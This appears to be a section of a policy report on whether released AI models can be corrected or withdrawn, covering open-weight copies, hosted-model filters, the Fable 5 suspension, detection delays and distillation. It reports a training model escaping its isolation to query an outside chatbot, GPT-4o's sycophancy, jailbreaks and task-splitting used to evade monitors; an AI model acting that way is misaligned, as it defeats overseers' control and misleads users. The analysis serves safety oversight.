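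A partial recall may also achieve less for a file than for a physical product, because files are easy to copy. If carmakers repair 80% of a batch of identical faulty cars, they prevent roughly 80% of the accidents the fault would have caused. If websites delete 999 of 1,000 copies of a file, they may prevent very little harm, because anyone who can still find the last copy can copy it again.

Tracing copies helps only if the holders cooperate. Car owners gain from a repair, so a recall letter is often enough. Someone who downloaded a model in order to misuse it gains nothing by deleting it, and even a developer who had that person's name and address could only ask, unless a court or the police intervened. Gated download therefore gives limited help, although the developer could use the list of names to warn honest users quickly, and they might well delete the file.

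Information is easier to contain when few people have it. The flu papers stayed private for months because everyone who had them was willing to wait. Thousands of people can have copies of a popular open model within a day, and they are unlikely to be as willing to wait.

The first premise still holds after these comparisons, with a narrow exception. A developer can recall weights if nobody else has downloaded them yet, or if everyone who has them is willing to give them up. This may be possible for an obscure model with a handful of downloads, but it is unlikely for a leading model, whose release many people are waiting for.

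### Whether fewer casual copies are worth having

A takedown usually makes a model less convenient to get. The official page disappears, searches no longer find the model, and a person who is only curious may give up. How much harm this prevents depends on who would have caused it.

Suppose that 100 people would misuse a model on a whim and 2 more are determined to. A takedown stops 90 of the 100 and neither of the 2. If they would all do the same small amount of harm, such as making fake nude pictures of a classmate, the takedown prevents 90 of 102 incidents, or 88% of the harm. If each determined person would instead do a thousand times as much harm as each casual one, it prevents about 4%. Reducing casual access therefore does a lot against common, low-skill abuse but very little against a rare catastrophe. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two results does not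 depend on the details.

Someone looking for a withdrawn model may be fairly determined but not very skilled, and an extra evening of searching unfamiliar websites might put them off. Takedowns also discourage businesses from building the model into products, which would have brought it to many more people. But a withdrawal also attracts attention. News coverage of WizardLM-2's deletion reported that copies were still available.

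A developer that discovers a serious danger soon after publication should normally take the file down, even though honest users also lose access. The developer loses little by doing so. But when deciding whether to publish, it shouldn't count on being able to act in time. Microsoft's researchers needed only to notice a missing item on a checklist, and they were still too slow. A missed capability is much harder to notice because the developer's tests have already failed to find it.

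## How far a hosted model can be corrected or withdrawn

The argument's second premise is that the developer of a hosted model can correct or withdraw it. This is mostly true technically. The provider runs every authorised copy, so a change can reach all customers at once, and nobody can simply put the old version back online the way strangers did with WizardLM-2. But the provider cannot take back what the model has already produced, and customer pressure or contract terms may stop it from correcting or withdrawing the model.

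### From filters to full withdrawal

The table lists a provider's main options, from the mildest to the most severe. The times are rough estimates for a provider that already knows about the problem and has decided to act.

| Measure | What it stops | How fast it can act | Whom else it hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on requests and answers | Requests that resemble a known misuse | Hours for a crude block, weeks for a well-trained filter | People whose harmless requests look similar |
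| Rate limit | Misuse that takes a great many requests | Minutes | Heavy users |
| Suspended account | One misuser, until they open another account | Minutes | Innocent users who look suspicious |
| Blocked region or use | Customers in one country, or one kind of work | Hours | Honest people in that country or line of work |
| Retraining | The behaviour itself, if the training works | Weeks | People who relied on the old behaviour |
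| Return to an earlier version | Whatever the earlier version cannot do | Hours, if the older model is still running | People who need the newer model |
| Full withdrawal | All further use through the provider | Hours | Every customer |

The filters are usually smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. Anthropic had to correct one soon after it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter in under three weeks that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.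 An older model, Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead.

Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It can make the filters stricter or looser at any time, which the developer of an open model cannot do for other people's copies. But a filter trained on one jailbreak may not stop the next, and Anthropic doubts that anyone can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both companies can patch their models, but a single jailbreak they miss is enough for an attacker.

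Rate limits and suspensions work poorly against an organised group. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of exchanging more than 16 million messages with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 per account, so a limit low enough to stop them would probably have affected many ordinary customers too. Resellers replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them, and one network ran more than 20,000 at once. Suspension works better against a lone misuser who has no second account ready.

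A limit on token use could still prevent some long attacks. No model in AISI's tests completed The Last Ones, the simulated company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A cap below that would hinder similar attacks, but it would also hinder large programming projects, and it would not prevent short answers that are dangerous in themselves.

Blocking a region depends on knowing where customers are. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but three companies bought access through resellers. A provider can restrict a use more easily when it has vetted the users first. OpenAI, for example, offers its strongest cyber and biology abilities only to approved defenders and researchers, and it can withdraw access from some of them because it knows who they are.

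In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use revealed failures that the tests before deployment had missed. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company built new tests from the failures, retrained the model to improve its behaviour, strengthened its own monitoring, and then restored limited access. This is an example of correcting a model after deployment, although the failures were in its behaviour and did not involve a hidden skill. The pause also disrupted little, since no outside customers depended on the model.

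Returning to an earlier version helps only if that version lacks the dangerous ability. In the Fable 5 case, every older or weaker model that Anthropic tried could write the same exploit demonstration. Reverting to one of them would not have removed the ability, but for the same reason, the jailbreak had given attackers little they could not get elsewhere.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

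On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic had given it only to a few trusted partners for defensive cyber work. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

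Anthropic received the US government's letter at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It cut off every customer the same day because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Mythos 5 came back first, on 26 June, for a set of US organisations that the government had approved. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed, according to Fortune (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days, but customers who used it through other companies' cloud services had to wait longer.

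Few products have been withdrawn as quickly or as completely. Outlook Business reports that a handful of firms, including Cisco and Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview, but the order had named only the two newer models. The withdrawal hurt other customers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cyber and technology sectors, which include companies that defend other people's networks.

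Anthropic obeyed the order but disagreed with it. It argued that a narrow jailbreak didn't justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Customers lost 19 days of service before they got the model back. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, the government caused that interruption over something close to a false alarm. A provider can reasonably suspend a model on fairly weak evidence because it can reverse the suspension as well as the release, provided that it doesn't do this often.

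The case is weaker evidence of what providers do by choice, since Anthropic acted only because the law required it.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI has built a faster way to stop its models, but mainly for its own research. Its Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping the jobs that run its models, can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. OpenAI included the system in *Managing frontier AI risk*, its statement of 18 November 2026 on how it handles models from training to release.

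A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how Control Room stops a job. A monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job. The next time the job requests output from the model, the server checks whether it still has permission and refuses. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because servers briefly store earlier permissions, and OpenAI is trying to remove it. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse requests by default. This default refusal covers all research jobs on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company is extending it to other research.

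Control Room covers every research job at OpenAI that runs a model. Customers use a separate, more centralised system with its own way of taking a model offline, so the 35-second figure does not describe how fast OpenAI could withdraw ChatGPT.

Shutdown time is also measured only from when someone gives the order. On 20 September, a model in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in its isolation. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and the job stopped about two and a half hours after that. Most of the delay came after the alert, so a faster shutdown mechanism would have saved little time unless someone had also decided sooner to use it.

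### What the provider cannot take back

When a provider switches off a model, its customers keep everything it has already written for them. The Amazon researchers still had their exploit code after 12 June. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, and OpenAI uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for misuse across several accounts. Such records may show who received a dangerous answer, but they don't erase it. If the answer was exploit code, the software's maker can still fix the flaw.

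A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the provider's filters. Withdrawing the hosted version would then cut off only customers, including any defending themselves against the thief. The weights of a leading model can fill more than a terabyte, which gives a provider some chance of noticing the transfer. But in OpenAI's July incident, its models reached the internet through an internal service for storing software packages, and an intruder might use a similar gap to get a file out.

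Customers can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, someone sends a strong model many prompts, records the answers and trains a weaker model to give similar ones. The strong model can also grade the weaker one's attempts, so the trainer knows which to reward. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions.

Anthropic says the three Chinese companies used exchanges with Claude to copy its abilities without permission. It attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which later released Kimi K3, and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Many of the exchanges targeted Claude's skill in programming, using tools and reasoning through long tasks. Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, other companies' observations. Its figures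 are fairly credible because it can count its own traffic. It is harder to know how much the copying helped. Anthropic also competes with these companies and uses the case to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic then released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic could ban the accounts it found, but it could not retrieve the millions of answers MiniMax had already collected, even by withdrawing Claude.

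A distilled copy is often weaker than the original, and it is unclear how well a missed capability would carry over. If the provider's filters block dangerous answers, the copier never collects them. But hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, so a model that learns to program from millions of harmless answers may also become better at attacks. The copy also lacks the original provider's filters, and its owner can publish the weights.

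Commey treats theft, distillation and resold access as parallel routes to the same capability. Each succeeds at some average rate per year, and if the routes are independent, the rates add up. To take invented figures, suppose a determined group would need ten years on average to steal a model and two years to distil an adequate copy. The rates are 0.1 and 0.5 per year, or 0.6 combined, so the group can expect to succeed by one route or the other in about 20 months. Perfect security against theft would lengthen that to only 24 months. Even if a provider guards its weights closely, others may still obtain the capability through its ordinary service.

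### Why a provider may leave a model running

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows that withdrawing a model can be hard even without technical obstacles. In August 2025, the company launched GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a flood of complaints that began almost immediately, some from people whose work routines had been disrupted and others from people who missed the older model's warmth. OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. ITPro reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to calm users with a promise about how the company would handle any later removal.

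OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o went more slowly. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. By then the company had made the personality of its newer models easier to adjust, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Some of them protested again, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported, but OpenAI went ahead. Business customers could keep GPT-4o inside their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, so removing it from ChatGPT took nearly eight months in all. The company continued to offer the model through the API.

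OpenAI was replacing a product in this case, not responding to an emergency. A company that found its model helping someone make a pathogen would presumably give less weight to complaints. It is more worrying when the evidence of danger is ambiguous and the loss to users is obvious, because a delay is then easy to justify.

Some customers may be able to limit a developer's power to change or withdraw a hosted model. On 5 June 2026, a week before the order against Fable 5, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI for the armed forces, the intelligence services and other national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs them to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that their missions depend on. Agencies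 must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although they may grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) expects the memorandum's principles to become contract requirements.

The rule has an obvious purpose, since people could die if a model stopped working in the middle of an operation. It still allows a correction that the government approves, so an urgent fix may depend on how quickly officials answer. It might also slow milder measures, because a retrained model or a strict new filter could count as a material change. The memorandum also covers what a company is able to do, as well as what it is allowed to do, so one way to comply would be to install the model on the government's own computers, out of the vendor's reach. The government could still switch off that copy, but the release would be irreversible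 for the developer.

### When a provider can really reverse a release

A provider that hosts a model can reverse its release but might not do so. Withdrawal seems easiest early, while few people depend on the model and an older one can replace it. Fable 5 had been out for three days when Anthropic suspended it, and OpenAI's long-running model had reached only internal users. GPT-4o, by contrast, had been part of ChatGPT for more than a year. These are only three cases, and the government forced one of them.

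Much depends on what the provider arranges before release. It can keep an older model running as a fallback, reserve the right to an emergency suspension in its contracts, and decide who may order a halt without waiting for a meeting. On the related problem of jailbreaks, Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic promises to start emergency measures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. Its example is one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, in which case the measures would start after the harm had begun.

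If a provider argues that it can release a hosted model on weaker evidence of safety because it can always withdraw the model, it should be able to say who would decide to do so, how soon they would decide, and what customers would use instead. If its contract with an army or a hospital forbids suspending the model, it should treat the release to that customer as close to irreversible, even if the weights have never left its servers.

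## How long misuse lasts before it is found and stopped

A provider can correct or withdraw a hosted model only once it knows that something is wrong. The exposure window therefore depends on how quickly someone notices the misuse, as well as on what the provider can do about it. The window has four parts:

1. from the model's release to the first misuse
2. from the first misuse to its detection
3. from detection to a fix
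4. from the fix to the moment it covers every user

A missed capability does no harm until someone misuses it, although attackers may already be preparing. A long period without misuse after release is weak evidence of safety, because it may only mean that few people have tried yet.

Banning an account can stop a misuser, but it leaves the capability in place for everyone else. Most published cases ended with bans, so they are better evidence of how fast providers catch misusers than of how fast they would correct a model.

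### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published dates for a whole window in one case, an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to do something rash. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company missed the problem. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

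OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back first, and paying users were due to get it later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder (2025). The episode lasted about five days.

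Few hosted models are likely to be corrected much faster. The sycophancy showed up in ordinary conversations, so many people could notice it and complain, and OpenAI had a recent version to go back to. Sycophancy is also a flaw in behaviour rather than a dangerous skill, and someone who wants help with a pathogen and discovers that a model can give it has no reason to complain.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

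In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Its members told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. They also divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic eventually detected the activity because it had gone on for so long.

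Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it found them and notified victims, then disclosed the case publicly in November. The disclosure gives no start date, so outsiders cannot tell how long the group went unnoticed.

Ten days is a long time compared with the attacks. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. Extracting a database took another two to six hours. Banning the accounts did not remove the intruders from their victims' networks. Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams, who could presumably carry on without Claude.

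All these figures come from Anthropic, which could see only what the group did with Claude. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports that outside researchers questioned how much of the attack the model carried out by itself.

### Cases from 2026

In one of the largest recent cases, a single attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against nine Mexican government bodies and stole hundreds of millions of citizens' records, according to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. Gambit Security, an outside security firm, recovered forensic material and dated the attack from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, or about seven weeks. An earlier summary, OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), says the theft ended in January.

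Schneier reports in *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* that Anthropic investigated Gambit's findings and banned the accounts involved. In a statement quoted by Claims Journal (2026), OpenAI said that it had also banned the attacker's accounts and that it valued Gambit's outreach. Neither company's statement gives the date it first noticed the attack.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In two of them, attackers used stolen API keys, the secret codes that identify a paying customer's software. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist spent a month attacking European political parties and media using only stolen keys, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets.

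The same report describes a platform that gave virologists access to AI models in countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated and banned the associated accounts that month, but the operator returned within days. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended any harm.

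Developers rarely publish the time from a model's release to its first misuse, so the table starts with detection.

| Case | First misuse to detection | Detection to fix | Fix to every user | Who supplied the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About 3 days from rollout | Hours for a stopgap, about a day to begin the rollback | About a day | OpenAI |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Not published | Bans over 10 days | Not published | Anthropic alone |
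| Mexican government, 2025–26 | Not published, but the attack lasted about 7 weeks | Not published | Not published | Gambit Security |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Not published, but one stolen key worked for about 3 weeks | Not published | Not published | Anthropic alone |
| Hacktivist, spring 2026 | Not published, but the campaign lasted a month | Not published | Not published | Anthropic alone |
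| Virology platform, May 2026 | Not published | Bans within the month | Incomplete, as the operator returned within days | Anthropic alone |
| Bird flu researcher, May 2026 | Several weeks of messages | Not published | Not published | Anthropic alone |

### What delays detection

People who misuse a model often hide it by splitting the work into requests that look innocent on their own. A request to write a web form looks harmless, even if the finished page will steal passwords. To detect the misuse, a provider has to connect requests across sessions and often across accounts. According to Anthropic, one man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news. Stolen API keys make these connections harder to find because the attacker's requests are mixed with the rightful owner's.

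The harmful part of the misuse may also happen outside the provider's platform. In April 2026, Anthropic found a Chinese company running more than 4,700 fake dating profiles on Claude, which had talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. The company's instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary companionship app, and no single conversation showed that customers were paying to talk to what they thought were real people. A different company's model suggested replies for the human staff. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also notes that misuse is seldom limited to one platform, so each provider may see only part of it.

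Privacy settings can remove the evidence. Some customers have "zero data retention", which means the provider does not store their requests and answers. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want this. The virology platform used it to hide what its users were asking, and its users could still reach Claude through such services after the bans. Stored records let a provider search for misuse that its filters missed. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for harm. Anthropic now considers some data retention necessary to offer advanced biological capabilities safely.

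Outsiders sometimes notice misuse before the model's developer does. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) credits WhatsApp with the lead that exposed a fraud ring in Cambodia. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a covert political campaign in Kenya. Such tips help most when misuse leaves traces on other companies' services or victims who know they have been harmed, and a person who quietly learns how to grow a virus may leave neither.

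Misuse of a missed capability is probably harder to detect than the misuse in these cases, because a provider builds its monitoring around the dangers it knows about. Anthropic's biology filter, for example, is mainly meant to keep novices away from known weapons. Two researchers who used Claude to study and redesign toxins met little resistance, by design, because the same work can lead to painkillers. Anthropic still noticed them and banned their accounts, but for using Claude from countries where it is not available.

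### What delays the fix and its spread

Once a provider has found misuse, it must decide how much to investigate before it acts. An early ban protects the next victim but may warn the rest of the group, who can switch accounts before the provider has found everyone involved. In the espionage case, Anthropic banned some accounts while it was still investigating. After finding misuse, Anthropic generally reports that it strengthened its safeguards but does not say when.

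A banned customer can continue the misuse by opening new accounts. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second set of accounts. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges from Alibaba between May and July 2026 and says the company used them for distillation.

Old model versions are another gap, because businesses keep them for software that depends on them, and their safeguards may be weaker than those on their successors. The bird flu researcher in the table was planning experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals. Because Anthropic's filters robustly block this kind of work on its stronger models, all the exchanges took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic began to retire it, on Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help. The safeguards therefore reduced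 the danger, but the researcher worked with the weaker models for weeks.

A provider that finds a missed capability in its newest model should check its older models too. If it fixes only the newest, people can keep misusing the capability in any older models that share it until the provider fixes or retires them.

### The comparison with software flaws

Security researchers have long measured similar delays in ordinary software. After a software maker discloses a flaw or publishes a patch, they usually measure how soon attackers exploit the flaw and how soon users install the patch. These delays added up in the theft of data from the credit agency Equifax. On 7 March 2017, the makers of Apache Struts, a tool for building websites, published a patch for a serious flaw. Equifax left one of its systems unpatched, and attackers entered it in mid-May. Equifax noticed them on 29 July, about eleven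 weeks later.

Attackers have since become faster. The security firm Mandiant estimated that the average time from patch to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 5 days in 2023. Most of that fall came before AI agents could do much of the work. Users have not kept up. Verizon estimated in 2024 that organisations took about 55 days to patch half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting.

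The newest figures on AI measure other parts of an attack, but they suggest that defenders will have even less time. According to Anthropic, one group in China set up Claude to search network device software for unknown flaws, and it produced more than a dozen possible ones in a month. The ShinyHunters affiliates went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another criminal attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, reusing a method that had worked once. The Next Web quotes Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI as saying that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

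A hosted model has a clear advantage over most software in the last part of the window, when a fix has to reach users. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o for everyone in about a day because users did not have to install anything. The provider can also change a filter without publishing the details, whereas a software patch shows attackers where the flaw was.

A quick fix does not speed up detection. If an attack takes three hours and the provider notices it after three days, the first victims will have lost their data, however fast the fix spreads.

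### The misuse that nobody has found

All the windows in the table end because somebody noticed the misuse. Larger collections also include only detected misuse. For example, Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Undetected misuse has no recorded end date, so it can't be included in an average of how long misuse lasts.

An average taken only from detected cases understates how long misuse lasts, because it leaves out campaigns that are still running. In an invented example, ten campaigns start on 1 January. The provider finds five after 10 days and three after 60 days, and the other two are still running at the end of the year. The eight detected campaigns lasted 29 days on average. Counting the other two at 365 days each raises the average to 96 days, which is still too low because those two have not ended.

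Publication introduces a different bias. Anthropic describes its published cases as notable and novel, not typical. A provider may ban a clumsy fraudster within minutes and never write about it, so published cases could last longer than most cases the provider detects. They may still be shorter or more conspicuous than the worst cases it misses. Sustained activity exposed the spies, while a customer of one reseller used Claude to draft an entire grant application on smallpox-like viruses in about an hour. A dangerous request that short would give a provider much less to notice.

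Outside tips offer a rough check on how much misuse a provider misses. If investigators independently found 20 campaigns and the provider already knew about 12 of them, it would be catching about 60% of the campaigns that outsiders can find. Anthropic's September report credits tips in individual cases but gives no such count. It also reports no misuse of the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of copying their abilities. This may well be because their stronger safeguards worked, but Anthropic would report the same result if it had missed other misuse.

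## Finding a missed capability after the weights are public

Anthropic uncovered the 2025 espionage campaign by examining what its customers were doing. The developer of an open model cannot do this, because people run the model on their own computers or rent a copy from another company. If the developer's tests missed a dangerous capability, it will probably learn of the capability from someone else, perhaps after an attack. By then the model may also be more dangerous than at release, because people will have found better ways to use it.

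### What the developer loses sight of

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts information about models in use into three kinds: where people have integrated a model and how much they use it, what they do with the applications built on it, and what harm results. The provider of a hosted model collects much of the first two kinds by running the service, while the developer of an open model has little more than download counts.

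A developer cannot tell from download counts how many people use its open model, let alone how many misuse it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). But an automated system may fetch the same file many times, and a company can download it once and serve thousands of customers.

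The developer of an open model never sees users' prompts, so it cannot notice someone who keeps asking about the same pathogen or who splits an attack into harmless-looking pieces. It also cannot easily link an incident to its model, because it has no records of prompts or responses to search. If the police recover malicious code from a victim's network, a hosted provider that keeps records can search them for that code and then check what else the customer asked for.

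Companies that host open models for paying customers still see some of how those models are used. They can keep records and filter requests, and many honest users will rely on them because a model as large as Kimi K3 is expensive to run. But the developer learns what these companies see only if they share it, and a cautious attacker can avoid them by renting a server and running the weights privately.

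### How published weights gain abilities

Published weights don't change, but people can keep getting more capability from them. One way is to give the model a larger token budget, which let the leading models in AISI's tests complete much longer cyber tasks. People who run an open model set their own budget and can afford a larger one as computing gets cheaper.

Bradley Brown and colleagues measured a similar effect in an open model in July 2024. They gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2 300 real programming problems from public software projects. It solved 15.9% with one attempt per problem and 56% with 250 attempts, counting a problem as solved if any attempt passed the project's tests. The best single-attempt result by any system at the time was 43%. The method depends on a reliable way to recognise a correct attempt. Someone breaking into a computer often has one, since a working exploit gives them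 access, but someone trying to grow a virus has to test each attempt in a laboratory.

Better software around a model can also make it more capable. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed techniques for improving a finished model, such as giving it tools or training it a little further. They estimated that the original training would have needed more than five times as much computing to match the gain from most techniques, and more than twenty times as much for some. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. These estimates come from benchmarks and older models, so they are only a rough guide to what a 2026 model might gain.

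Casper and colleagues point out that a model designed to resist hostile fine-tuning may withstand thousands of steps of it, but an attacker may need only minutes and tens of dollars to run that many. Removing a refusal is easier than adding a new ability, because the model can already do what it was refusing to do. Teaching a model expertise it lacks takes suitable data and someone who can judge the results.

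Some developers try to keep that expertise out of their models by filtering hazardous material from the training data. Tse and colleagues regard this as one of the most durable defences, but a user can supply the missing material by connecting the model to a search tool or a folder of documents. A second model can also supply capabilities that the first lacks. In 2024, Erik Jones and colleagues split harmful tasks in two, giving the difficult but innocent-looking parts to a strong model with safeguards and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model without them. Together, the models produced hacking scripts and insecure code much more often than either did alone. A developer that tests its open model only in isolation would miss what it can do in combination with another model.

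Hosted models gain from the same techniques, but their providers can test them again and tighten the filters. The developer of an open model should also repeat its tests, although it cannot make users adopt a fix if the results are bad. The gains also have limits. On AISI's healthcare benchmark, extra computing soon stopped improving performance.

### What outside researchers find

Publishing the weights also lets many more people look for problems. Researchers can retrain the model, study its internal activity and run tests that look alarming without a provider closing their accounts. Bengio and colleagues think this makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will identify harmful flaws. Much remains to be tested. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open models from 2025 and early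 2026. Only one met all four of the evaluation approaches they propose for such models, and most met none.

Dated cases are scarce. In these four, the delay runs from the release to the publication of the finding.

| Release | What outsiders reported | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, July 2023 | A little fine-tuning removes its safeguards | About 11 weeks |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, June 2024 | It solves far more problems when given many attempts | About 6 weeks |
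| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | It blocked none of 50 harmful prompts in a test by Cisco | 11 days |
| LAION-5B, March 2022 | Some of its links led to suspected child sexual abuse material | Nearly 21 months |

Researchers found the model weaknesses quickly, but they were testing for things they had reason to expect. None of the cases involved a dangerous skill that a developer had searched for and missed. Outsiders did not always need the weights. Anyone can send harmful prompts to a hosted model, and the researchers who removed Llama 2's safeguards also removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Public files may also go without close inspection. Developers used the LAION-5B dataset for well over a year before the Stanford researchers reported the problem.

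Governments also examine open models. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later assessed Z.AI's GLM-5.2, which came out on 16 June. A government body like this can test for dangers that most outsiders cannot. A hobbyist can safely check whether a model breaks into a practice network, but checking whether it helps someone make a pathogen takes specialist knowledge, a secure laboratory and legal permission. Outsiders will therefore probably find a missed cyber capability sooner than a missed biological one.

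Tech Against Terrorism, which works to counter terrorist use of the internet, tested how readily 27 leading models assist terrorists, using almost 2,500 prompts. About a third of the answers would have given an attacker usable help, and open models with their safety controls removed complied with almost every request, according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026). Each prompt was a single request, so the test could not show whether anyone would manage to carry out an attack with the answers. Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* distinguishes a model's capability, which sets the upper limit of the threat, from its willingness to cooperate. The altered models' near-total compliance is mainly evidence of willingness.

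A researcher who finds a dangerous capability has to decide whom to tell. With ordinary software, researchers usually inform the maker privately and publish once a patch is ready. No patch will reach an attacker's copy of an open model, so a public warning helps defenders prepare but also shows attackers which model to download. It makes sense to inform the developer, the hosting sites and the relevant government agency first, and to leave the method out of any public warning.

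Openness may therefore shorten the search for a capability that many people can test cheaply, while making actual misuse harder to notice.

### Indirect signs of misuse

A developer unable to monitor how people use its open model can look at how they use similar hosted models. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons work, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The developer of a comparable open model could reasonably assume that some people are trying the same with its weights, but it would not learn how many or whether they succeed. People who most want to avoid monitoring are also the most likely to prefer an open model, so misuse of hosted models may be a poor sample.

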